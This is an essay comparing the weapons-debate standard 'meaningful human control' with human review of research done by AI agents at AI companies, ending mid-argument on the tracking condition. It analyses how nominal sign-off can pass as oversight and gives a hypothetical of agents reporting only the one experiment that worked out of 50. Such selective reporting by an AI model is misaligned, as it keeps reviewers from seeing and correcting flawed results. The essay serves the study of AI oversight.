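# Does "Meaningful Human Control" Clarify or Obscure the Oversight of Automated AI Research?

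## Where the phrase comes from and what it would be applied to

"Meaningful human control" is the requirement that people have real, not merely formal, control over what an autonomous system does. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets once a person has switched them on. Diplomats and campaigners have argued over it for more than a decade without agreeing how much control is enough. A similar problem has now appeared in companies that build AI, where AI systems do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. Some of this is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and a mistake in it can end up in the systems it was supposed to make safe. People at these companies still sign off on the work. If "meaningful human control" became the standard for that sign-off,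 it might clarify what a reviewer has to do, or it might obscure this, in which case a more exact standard should replace it.

### A phrase from weapons diplomacy

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law, put the phrase into circulation in 2013. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, traces it to a policy paper on Britain's approach to unmanned systems, where he finds two different uses a page apart. The first is a request that the government "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks". This is a positive duty, though "elaborate" implies that somebody still had to work out its content. The second is a request that Britain promise not to develop weapons that could attack without such control, which makes the phrase the test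 for a ban. Zamani finds this confusing, with some reason, since a ban needs a clear threshold, whereas a state can meet a duty by degrees. Even so, by May 2014 the phrase was a term of art at the United Nations talks on conventional weapons.

The reasoning behind it is easiest to see in a later briefing for those talks by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Moyes was Article 36's managing partner. They start from two premises:

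1. People broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
2. A person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

The second premise is the reason for the adjective. An army could satisfy the first by seating someone next to the button.

Roff and Moyes deliberately left open how much control counts as meaningful, between a machine acting alone and a person who fully understands each attack. They treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a collective definition, and describe it as "a space for discussion and negotiation". They offer some general features that strengthen control, such as reliable technology and time to intervene, but leave negotiators to decide whether control should cover the technology or the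 wider situation in which people use it, how much of it engineers could program in, and whether any fundamental threshold exists. They expected many of the answers to be political.

A second vocabulary describes human involvement by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens. A person *on the loop* watches and can veto. A person *off the loop* only sets the system up beforehand. These labels don't describe what the person knows. The button-presser in the second premise is in the loop, nominally the strictest of the three arrangements, but does not have what Roff and Moyes would count as control. Someone on the loop who understands the system and has ten minutes to stop it may have much more control.

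### Automated AI research and its oversight

Automated AI research is AI research in which AI agents do much of the work. An agent here is a language model that works through a task over many steps, running code and using other tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research process into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can reach any of these stages, and can range from a model that suggests hypotheses to a team of AI agents that does everything.

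They define oversight of the research process as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs the actor wants, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. An actor can have understanding or control without the other. A researcher may fully understand an experiment but have no authority to stop it, while a director may have the authority to stop any experiment but not know which ones should be stopped.

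What Chan and colleagues ultimately care about is the oversight gap:

$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight needed} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

They distinguish both quantities from oversight *capacity*, meaning the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available to a laboratory. A laboratory with plenty of capacity can still achieve little oversight, because review costs money or because nobody bothers.

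Automation could widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs, and a laboratory can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not tolerate. Agents also take over routine work, which gives researchers more time for checking (though they may spend it making models more capable instead). But agents produce more experiments and decisions per week, all of which may need review, and their results may be harder to follow. People who stop doing hands-on work also lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot errors.

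The definition does not specify how much oversight is needed. Chan and colleagues decline to set a level because different actors would trade assurance against cost and research speed differently, and they look only at changes. Their measure can therefore show that a laboratory's oversight is getting worse, but not whether it was ever good enough. "Meaningful" could serve as the standard for how much oversight is enough.

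### How far automation has gone

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI's share of its code had risen from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But quantity still matters for oversight, because somebody or something has to check all the code.

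Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) provides a figure that covers more of the research process than code alone. It introduced three regular measurements: how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and where its computing power goes. Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to the Reuters story that KSL carried as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic also said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

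The definition of "leads" comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". As Bodkin and colleagues point out, this definition doesn't require the human to understand the outputs.

The person also doesn't approve the steps along the way. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. That took more than a billion decisions in the month. Reuters reports that about one in 47,000 of them blocked an action, which works out to just over 21,000 blocked actions. No workforce could make a billion such decisions by hand, so the approval of single actions must be almost entirely automatic, with people involved at the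 level of the task or the result.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research.

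Some alignment research is already done this way. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. Anthropic notes that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Human control over this project was therefore almost entirely in the set-up.

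Nearly all of these figures come from the companies, so it is fair to question how far to trust them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) described the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since made the one serious outside assessment. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani of the Associated Press reported that METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI itself a large part of the reason. But Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed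 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The overall trend seems secure, but the exact percentages deserve less confidence.

### What importing the phrase would mean

The two premises carry over fairly easily to automated AI research. It would be unacceptable for AI systems to conduct research with no human control at all, and signing an agent's report without understanding it would not count as control.

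The first difficulty in applying the phrase to research is deciding what people should control. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks, and an attack has a time, a place and a target. In research, the corresponding unit could be a single action by an agent, an experiment, a finished report, or the decision to train and release the next model. Whether a laboratory meets the standard depends on which unit is chosen. By OpenAI's account, people are firmly in the loop for the release decision, but no one at Anthropic could be in the loop for every single action. A regulator who wrote the phrase into a rule without naming the unit would in effect let each laboratory choose a unit for which it already meets the requirement.

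Two other features of the military setting would not carry over to research. The law of armed conflict tells a military commander what to weigh, but a person reviewing an experiment has no comparable body of law to apply. The timing also differs, because a flawed research finding does damage only when somebody relies on it. That leaves more time to catch the error but also more time for it to spread. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws which reach a trained model are expensive to fix, since the laboratory has to retrain the model, and that the laboratory may never detect them. Zamani's complaint about the 2013 paper would apply here too, because the phrase could mean either that laboratories must organise review well or that there is a kind of automated research they must not do.

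The nearest existing commitment is worded differently. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, produced a list of "red lines" at their meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, as Silicon UK reported in *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024). One red line in the Dialogues' *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also applies to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers much of what automated AI research is for. The scientists had no power to bind any laboratory. In a later text, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the Dialogues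 asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

"Approval" requires a person in the loop, and "assistance" requires that person to contribute to the work, but neither requires the person to understand it. Work led by Claude would probably satisfy the statement, since a human corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", so they think a laboratory that wants to honour the statement must make sure its people understand what the AI has written. That interpretation is reasonable, but it adds a condition that the signatories did not write down. The second premise adds the same condition to the first.

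Other wording from laboratories and lawmakers comes close to the phrase, but most of it states only the first premise. OpenAI says that whether to proceed towards AI that improves itself must depend on "our ability to preserve human control". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build their own, better successors. Neither quotation specifies how much control or oversight would be enough. According to Computer Weekly's summary in *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* (2024), 27 governments and the European Union at that year's summit named AI that acts "without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI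 Act goes further by requiring designers of high-risk systems to make it possible for overseers to understand what the systems can and cannot do. But that rule governs the design of certain systems and does not cover whether a researcher has understood an experiment. Bodkin and colleagues come closest in both wording and subject when they conclude, about AI research itself: "Explicit human approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the system."

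### An invented laboratory

A hypothetical laboratory helps show what is at stake between the two premises. Its agents do alignment research and file 240 reports a week, which three people review. A reviewer can accept a report, send it back for correction, or stop the line of work, and no result goes into use without a reviewer's signature. Each reviewer has 20 hours a week for this, so together they have 60 hours, or 15 minutes a report. A careful reading, in which the reviewer checks the code and data against the conclusions, takes three hours.

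The reviewers can divide their time evenly and give each report a twelfth of the time a careful reading needs, or they can read 20 reports properly and approve the other 220 almost unread. If every report needs a careful reading, the laboratory needs 720 hours of review a week, which is 660 more than it has, and it would have to employ 36 reviewers on these terms instead of three. If most reports are routine and checking a sample is enough, the shortfall is smaller and may be zero. In either case, the laboratory can truthfully state that a person approved every result.

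## The case that the phrase obscures

Critics think "meaningful human control" would let this laboratory claim much more than that. They argue that the phrase doesn't specify what it requires, and that it lets people who disagree sound as if they agree. They add that an organisation can satisfy it with reviewers who change nothing, and that it covers several purposes that call for different arrangements. None of these critics was writing about automated AI research, so their complaints may not all apply to it.

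### Three states that endorse the same words

Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all declare their support for the phrase:

- State X thinks that a person must give informed approval to each possible action of the weapon.
- State Y thinks that a person must be able to oversee the weapon and veto what it does.
- State Z thinks that the original programming can be enough on its own.

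The three states' definitions of the requirement correspond to the in, on and off the loop arrangements. All three are realistic. Campaigners for a ban favour State X's reading, because it would in effect allow only semi-autonomous weapons. Crootof illustrates State Z's reading with a report from the 2014 United Nations talks, which said an American delegate had implied that people would of course control autonomous weapons, since their creators are responsible for their programming. If all three states signed a treaty that used the phrase without defining it, the treaty would prohibit nearly every autonomous weapon or almost none, depending on which state was interpreting it.

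Groups that have tried to define the phrase disagree about what it requires. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, proposed that a commander must be fully aware of the target area, take an active mental part in the attack, and be able to call it off quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, asked only for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, a tested weapon, and a trained operator. It also pointed out that the stricter list would rule out most projectiles in history, since even a thrown rock cannot be called back.

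Crootof thinks such lists help, but expects states to move their argument to what counts as "informed", "sufficient" or "proper". The lists also leave open whose decision matters. The commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack and the soldier who carries it out all have some kind of control. Supporters of the requirement are divided on this too: ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, says that the consensus ends at exactly the point where somebody has to say what makes control meaningful. (Crootof nevertheless defends the imprecision as useful in international law.)

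### Agreement on paper

A phrase that different parties can all sign is very useful to anyone trying to get them to negotiate. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written after a 2024 conference in Vienna, Heather Roff says this was the intention behind "meaningful human control". She recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states talking about a binding prohibition. That aim is respectable, but a phrase chosen for it will tend to postpone disagreements.

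Zamani found that the founding paper used "meaningful human control" for both a duty and a ban, which suggests that the phrase was ambiguous from the start. The Lieber Institute article describes three further readings in the debate since then: a moral imperative that preserves human dignity in war, an operational test of whether people are still making the decisions, and a way of ensuring compliance with existing law. The Red Cross would apply meaningful human control to a weapon's "critical functions", while some states want it at every stage from design to attack. Zamani concludes that without further work the phrase may provide neither ethical protection nor practical compliance.

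The best-known objection comes from the United States. Its entry in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the Secretary-General that reproduces the views of governments, says that American policy does not use terms like "meaningful human control", because concentrating on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. For the American government the important question is whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend. The detailed reasons are in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the same talks:

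- People interpret "human control" in different ways, and this gets in the way of discussion.
- Control systems vary so much between weapons that a lesson from one may be of little use for another.
- Control is a means. The law of armed conflict aims at such things as distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding excessive harm, and it has never treated control as an end in itself.
- Autonomous functions can give people more control over the use of force, as when a homing missile reaches the target its operator chose.
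- People remain responsible for a decision to use force whether or not they steer the weapon by hand.

The paper's most useful example is a US Air Force safety system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. For those few seconds the pilot has less control over the aircraft, but the result is much closer to what the pilot wants. Automated research has close equivalents. For example, a program that stops an agent from training a model on its test questions takes a decision away from people, but makes the experiment more like the one the researchers meant to run. A standard that counted human decisions would treat this as a loss of human control.

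The United States also bases its position on a distinction between control and judgement. It argues that an operator might exercise "meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system" and still show little judgement, if all the operator does is reflexively press a button to approve the strikes the system recommends. Its fuller 2024 submission to the Secretary-General repeats the example almost word for word. But Roff and Moyes's second premise excludes very nearly the same operator. The American government and the phrase's originators therefore disagree about whether such an operator has meaningful control.

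Roff thinks the disagreement is mostly verbal. Roff says meaningful human control was always about the processes and rules that people create to govern the use of weapons, never about physical control, so the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" means essentially the same thing. If Roff is right, the United States spent years objecting to something the phrase never meant. That would weaken the American objection but support the critics' general complaint, because a phrase that government lawyers can misread for so long is a poor way to tell anybody what to do. Roff still supports the idea but reports seeing little clarity come out of ten years of work on it.

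The American objection is weak in another respect. The United States develops and uses weapons with autonomous functions, so it has an interest in resisting new limits. Its own standard is no more exact, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and the United States describes "appropriate" as a flexible term. The point about ends and means is better, and it doesn't depend on who makes it. People want control over a weapon or a research agent because they want certain results, and a standard that mentions only control doesn't specify those results.

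### Presence without influence

Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, would keep "human" and "control" but drop "meaningful", which he considers vague and too passive. Under the norms that states have been discussing, control means having mechanisms for intervening and people in the chain of command who can be held accountable. A user could have all of this without any continuing obligation to use it, as in Holland Michel's example of a kill switch that nobody will ever touch.

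Holland Michel proposes replacing the phrase with "mindful human control". A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and also monitors their own state of mind, checking whether they are too tired to decide, whether a bias is affecting how they see a target, and whether they lack information they need. Weapon designers could encourage this through the interface, for example by making the user check other sources for nearby civilians before approving an attack. Holland Michel accepts that it may be too late to change the vocabulary, but suggests that investigators could at least assess mindfulness after an incident by asking whether the user was attentive or simply trusted the machine.

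Requiring mindfulness addresses the reviewer who could intervene but doesn't bother. It helps much less when a reviewer wants to intervene but can't. Someone who has 15 minutes for a report that takes three hours to check can be mindful throughout and still not finish checking it. Holland Michel also calls the mindfulness standard "measurable" but doesn't propose a measure.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human supervision although the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. This is much the same as nominal review, in which a person signs off but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. It can develop without anyone planning it. Kasneci and Kasneci describe people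 and AI systems adapting to each other under pressure from the organisation, until reviewers just confirm what the system produced. The problem may not show in the records, because a reviewer who approves almost everything could be supervising an excellent system or could have stopped checking its output.

Kasneci and Kasneci's perspective article presents no new data and doesn't estimate how common fictional oversight is. But it adds a case that "mindful" leaves out, that of a reviewer who has a duty to exercise control but lacks the means, whereas Holland Michel's user has the means but no duty to use them. An AI company could have both problems at once, with a research director who is entitled to stop any project but never looks at one, and junior reviewers who must sign everything but have time to read very little. In both cases a person has a formal role, and the company could describe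 the arrangement as human control.

### Several purposes and one signature

People who call for human control want it for at least five reasons, and each puts the human in a different place.

If the purpose of human control is to prevent errors, the person belongs wherever they catch the most errors. Experiments would have to establish where that is, and it could be nowhere for a task that the machine does better alone. If the purpose is to have somebody to hold responsible, almost any assignment will do if it is clear beforehand. If it is to protect the dignity of the people whom a weapon might kill, a human being has to make the final decision, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. If it is to give those affected a say, they need some of the control themselves, and an operator inside the organisation can't exercise it for them. If it is to maintain public trust in an institution,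 the appearance of control may be enough.

The phrase doesn't settle which of these is meant, or even whose control is at issue. Designers, operators, the people affected and governments could all have a claim to control, over anything from the training data to the decision to use the system. "Meaningful" might also describe the human instead of the control, so that the phrase requires a suitably qualified person. A laboratory could then meet the requirement by hiring excellent researchers as reviewers, even if it gave them no time to review the work.

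In a 2015 article for Just Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre found three separate worries among advocates of the phrase: that nobody would be accountable for what an autonomous weapon did, that soldiers would offload the moral burden of killing, and that the weapons would go out of control. They thought a good definition should deal with all three, and warned that without one the phrase might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

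But an arrangement that serves one of these purposes can fail another. Crootof gives an example of control without accountability. A trained operator with good information deploys a well-tested weapon, which then does something unpredictable that seriously violates the laws of war. The operator's control is meaningful by most proposed definitions, but no one is criminally liable, because international criminal law requires wilful action and nobody acted wilfully.

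*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the reverse case, in which somebody is accountable without having had much control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame when a highly automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The analogy is deliberately inexact, because the moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

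Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A clogged filter, a recurring problem that managers had ignored, led to a shutdown. A relief valve opened as it should but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information. Other people had designed the control room and made the maintenance decisions, yet most of the public blame went to the operators.

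A required signature can produce the same result in research. It identifies someone to hold responsible, which is one thing people want from human control. But it may also weaken error prevention. A company that can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong has less reason to pay for more reviewing, and colleagues who know an expert will sign at the end may check less carefully.

The five purposes do not matter equally here. No one's dignity is at stake when a machine rather than a person decides that an experiment has worked. The purposes that matter are mainly preventing error and maintaining responsibility, along with protecting outsiders' interest in what AI companies build. Public trust is an awkward purpose because the companies want it too, and because it is the only one that nominal review might be enough to achieve.

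### The laboratory makes its claim

Suppose the three reviewers in the invented laboratory choose to read 20 of the week's 240 reports properly and approve the other 220 almost without reading them. The laboratory announces that its research is under meaningful human control. It can defend that claim under any of Crootof's three interpretations of the phrase.

- **As State X would.** A person approved every report before anyone used it. State X wants the approval to be informed, and the laboratory will answer that its reviewers are experts who had access to all the code and data.
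- **As State Y would.** A reviewer can stop any line of work at any time. The laboratory doesn't need to show that anyone has done so recently, because a veto is a power and can exist unused.
- **As State Z would.** People chose the research questions, wrote the agents' instructions and decided which tests a result must pass.

The laboratory can truthfully make all three statements without changing anything. Its reviewers still read 20 reports a week, so if they pick at random, a flawed report has only a one in twelve chance of a careful reading. An outsider can't tell that from the announcement, or even which of the three claims it makes.

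Suppose one of the 220 reports recommends a training method that seems to make models more honest, but the agents had mistakenly tested the model on examples it had already seen in training. The laboratory uses the method on its next model. Months later somebody discovers the mistake, looks up who approved the report, and finds the name of a reviewer who signed 80 reports that week in the 20 hours allowed. The manager who decided on 20 hours didn't sign anything. The review failed to catch the error, and the reviewer becomes a crumple zone, as in Elish's reactor case, taking the blame for a mistake they could have prevented only by neglecting other reports.

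### Vagueness, ambiguity and bad faith

The example mixes several faults, some of which would remain if the laboratory had adopted a different phrase, so it is less damaging than it looks. It helps to separate vagueness from ambiguity. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with unclear borders, so some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not. An ambiguous term, such as "bank", has several meanings, so a person can use it precisely and still be misunderstood.

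"Meaningful human control" has both faults. Let $c(p,u,t)$ stand for the degree of control that a person $p$ has over a unit of work $u$ at a stage $t$ of the process. Nobody knows how to calculate such a quantity, but it shows what a complete standard would have to contain:

$$c(p,u,t) \geq \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the amount of control that counts as meaningful. The phrase gives no value for $\theta$, and this makes it vague. It also doesn't say who $p$ is, what $u$ is or when $t$ is, and this makes it ambiguous. States X, Y and Z are mostly disagreeing about $u$ and $t$. (The United States and Roff disagree about $c$ itself, since one takes it to mean handling the weapon and the other takes it to mean governing its use.)

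Vagueness is the phrase's less serious fault. Suppose two honest inspectors agree that a reviewer must understand each report before approving it. They might disagree about whether 90 minutes per report is enough, but they would agree that a whole day is and ten seconds is not. Crootof makes the same observation about weapons. A well-trained and informed person who monitors and approves every action clearly has meaningful control, an uninformed person who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on is a "human rubber stamp", and the hard cases fall in the wide grey area between them. Many workable rules, such as "reasonable care", have a grey area too.

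Ambiguity can do more harm than vagueness because it also affects the clear cases. If one inspector visits the reviewers and the other reads the agents' instructions, they may disagree about every laboratory, even the best and worst, and inspecting more laboratories won't resolve the disagreement. But ambiguity is also easier to repair. "A qualified researcher must understand and approve each report before anyone relies on it" specifies who must exercise control, over what, and when, leaving only ordinary vagueness about "qualified" and "understand". Diplomats find such sentences hard to write because each one may lead a country to refuse to sign. A company writing its own rules doesn't need other parties to sign, so it lacks that excuse for using the phrase without defining it.

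One way to sort the remaining complaints is to substitute a rival phrase and see whether each complaint still applies. The complaint about presence without influence mostly does. A laboratory could approve 220 unread reports under "explicit human approval" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", and even under "mindful human control", though that would be slightly harder to defend. Holland Michel comes close to admitting this by saying that the existing proposals, if states applied them in good faith, would require "a certain amount of human deliberation". The problem is then largely bad faith, which a different adjective would not prevent.

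This defence has limits. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a decline that requires no bad faith, only more work for the same number of reviewers. People can evade any rule, but some rules are harder to evade. A laboratory that must show how many planted errors its reviewers caught has to do some work to look good, while one that need only assert meaningful human control does not.

The complaint about mixed purposes is serious because it applies even to people who are trying to comply. A conscientious director with money for one improvement might have to choose between extra reading time, which would catch more errors, and a better record of who decided what, which would make responsibility clearer. "Meaningful human control" covers both without indicating which matters more. "Appropriate human judgment" has the same fault, which a rule could avoid by stating its purpose.

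### What "meaningful" was meant to exclude

Defenders of the phrase deny that it blesses nominal review. They argue that its proponents chose the adjective to rule such review out, as the second premise makes explicit. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, conceded that any adjective before "human control" would be ambiguous but preferred "meaningful" partly because, in a passage that Crootof quotes, "it implies human meaning rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic". Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, likewise reports that the literature has converged on the view that "mere" human control is insufficient, which is why people insist on the adjective. On this account, fictional oversight violates the standard, so critics are wrong to cite it as a defect of the phrase.

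This is a good answer for the 220 unread reports. Anyone who knows the history of the phrase can tell the laboratory that signing them was not meaningful control, and the laboratory would have no serious reply.

The exclusion is in a briefing paper, so a laboratory that adopts the three-word phrase does not thereby adopt the exclusion. The United States took part in the same talks, yet its working paper, which appeared two years after the briefing, still credited a reflexive button-presser with "meaningful control". Some governments seem to have concluded that they need to write the exclusion down. The United Nations report records that several states regard "nominal human input" as insufficient. A submission from the State of Palestine, reproduced in the report, defines this as input that a person makes after the system is running and that does not materially affect the process, so that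 the outcome is the same as it would have been without the person. This definition is much clearer than "meaningful", and Palestine added it because it feared that a single mindless click could take a weapon outside the rules altogether.

The exclusion also covers only the worst case. Suppose the reviewers divide their time evenly, so that every report gets 15 minutes. A reviewer reads the summary, looks at the main graph, runs one quick check and sometimes asks the agent a question. This reviewer is not pressing a button "without cognitive clarity or awareness", but has not checked the code and data against the conclusions either. The second premise leaves open whether such a review is good enough, even though this situation is probably more common than the worst case in laboratories that take their duties fairly seriously.

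The exclusion doesn't rule out State Z's reading either. The people who choose the research questions and write the agents' instructions may do so with great care and complete understanding, which is all the clarity and awareness that the second premise requires, and then never see a report. A laboratory that relied on them could even quote Roff, who helped develop the concept and describes human control as processes and rules that people set up and govern. The quotation would be a stretch if the laboratory had only a careful set-up, because Roff wants those rules to operate before, during and after the use of force.

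## The case that the phrase clarifies

Defenders of "meaningful human control" accept that a reviewer can't learn what to do from three words. They expected other people to work out the details, and since 2013 campaigners, military analysts, diplomats, philosophers and engineers have proposed conditions that would make human control meaningful. These conditions overlap more than the quarrel over the phrase suggests, and the invented laboratory would fail most of them.

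### Four lists of conditions

In May 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a critic of autonomous weapons, gave the United Nations talks a list of what it called the minimum necessary conditions for meaningful control. The list is the strictest of the four. It requires enough time to deliberate, as well as full awareness and the power to call off an attack.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, drew up the Center for a New American Security's list by looking at how soldiers already use weapons that nobody objects to and asking what those cases have in common. Their most useful comparison for research is between someone who presses a button to fire whenever a light comes on and a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. Both act entirely on information from machines, but the pilot combines it with knowledge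 of the missile, the target and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. Getting information from a machine therefore doesn't rule out control. This matters for automated research because a reviewer sees very little that the agents didn't produce.

They also suggest that people need enough information to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful, but don't need complete information. A pilot can rely on the people who chose the target, as long as this isn't blind trust, and each person is responsible for their own part.

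The third list is Article 36's, from Moyes's 2016 paper, which Crootof quotes. The fourth comes from the United Nations report of 2024, which summarises the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*) but doesn't commit any state to the list. Zamani's Lieber Institute article sets out the fourth list's six elements, which the table below groups with the other three lists.

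| Condition | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Article 36, 2016 | United Nations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Full awareness of the target area | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Accurate information on the aim, the technology and the context | Enough about the system and its context to comply with the law |
| Judgement | Active thought, with time to deliberate | Informed, conscious decisions | Timely judgement and action | Judgement to the extent that the law requires |
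| Power to intervene | Rapid suspension of the attack | Not required | Potential for timely intervention | Power to interrupt the system or change its objectives |
| A dependable system | Not listed | Design, testing and operator training | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Limits on tasks, targets, duration, area and scale |
| Accountability | Not listed | Follows from the other conditions | Accountability to a certain standard | Not listed |

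All four lists require information and judgement. Three also require a power to intervene, and the fourth, by Horowitz and Scharre, omits it only because armies have always used projectiles that nobody can call back. A laboratory can usually stop relying on a research result, at least until it has trained a model with it, so a standard for research could include the power to intervene.

The agreement has limits. Zamani points out that "to the extent required" by law could refer to existing rules or to ones that states have yet to write. He also thinks the United Nations list mixes general aims, such as legal compliance, with technical features that suit only some weapons.

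People can write useful conditions for human control without the phrase, which may limit how much credit it deserves. In November 2012, before Article 36 had published the phrase, the US Defense Department issued a directive that required realistic testing, interfaces that operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions off, and training. Its stated aim was "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the items that Horowitz and Scharre reproduce from the directive are mostly about the weapon and its operating procedures. The lists that followed the phrase go further into what a person must know and think about before deciding.

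### Why presence in the loop is not enough

A list doesn't explain why its items belong together or settle whether a careful set-up can replace later review, as State Z would claim it can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They are philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where much of the later work on the subject has also taken place.

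A person can be in the loop and still lack control. They may be able to influence one part of the process but not another part that matters more. For example, if research agents run 50 experiments and report only the one that worked, a reviewer can reject the report but has no influence over the selection that made it misleading. A person may also have too little information or too few options, or may make a real contribution to the outcome while misunderstanding what the system can do.

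Their positive account comes from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action when they have *guidance control* over it. This requires two things of the process that leads to the action:

- **It responds to reasons.** If there were a strong reason to act differently, the process would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them from going outside to help a stranger may see the reason perfectly well, but the phobia prevents them from acting on it.
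- **It is the person's own.** They have taken responsibility for it, knowing that it affects the world and that others may hold them answerable. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. In their account, responsiveness to reasons becomes the *tracking condition*, ownership becomes the *tracing condition*, and both are necessary for meaningful human control.

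### Tracking

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. To explain "respond", Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let $P$ be some claim about the world and $B(P)$ the belief that it is true. A belief tracks the truth when two conditionals hold:

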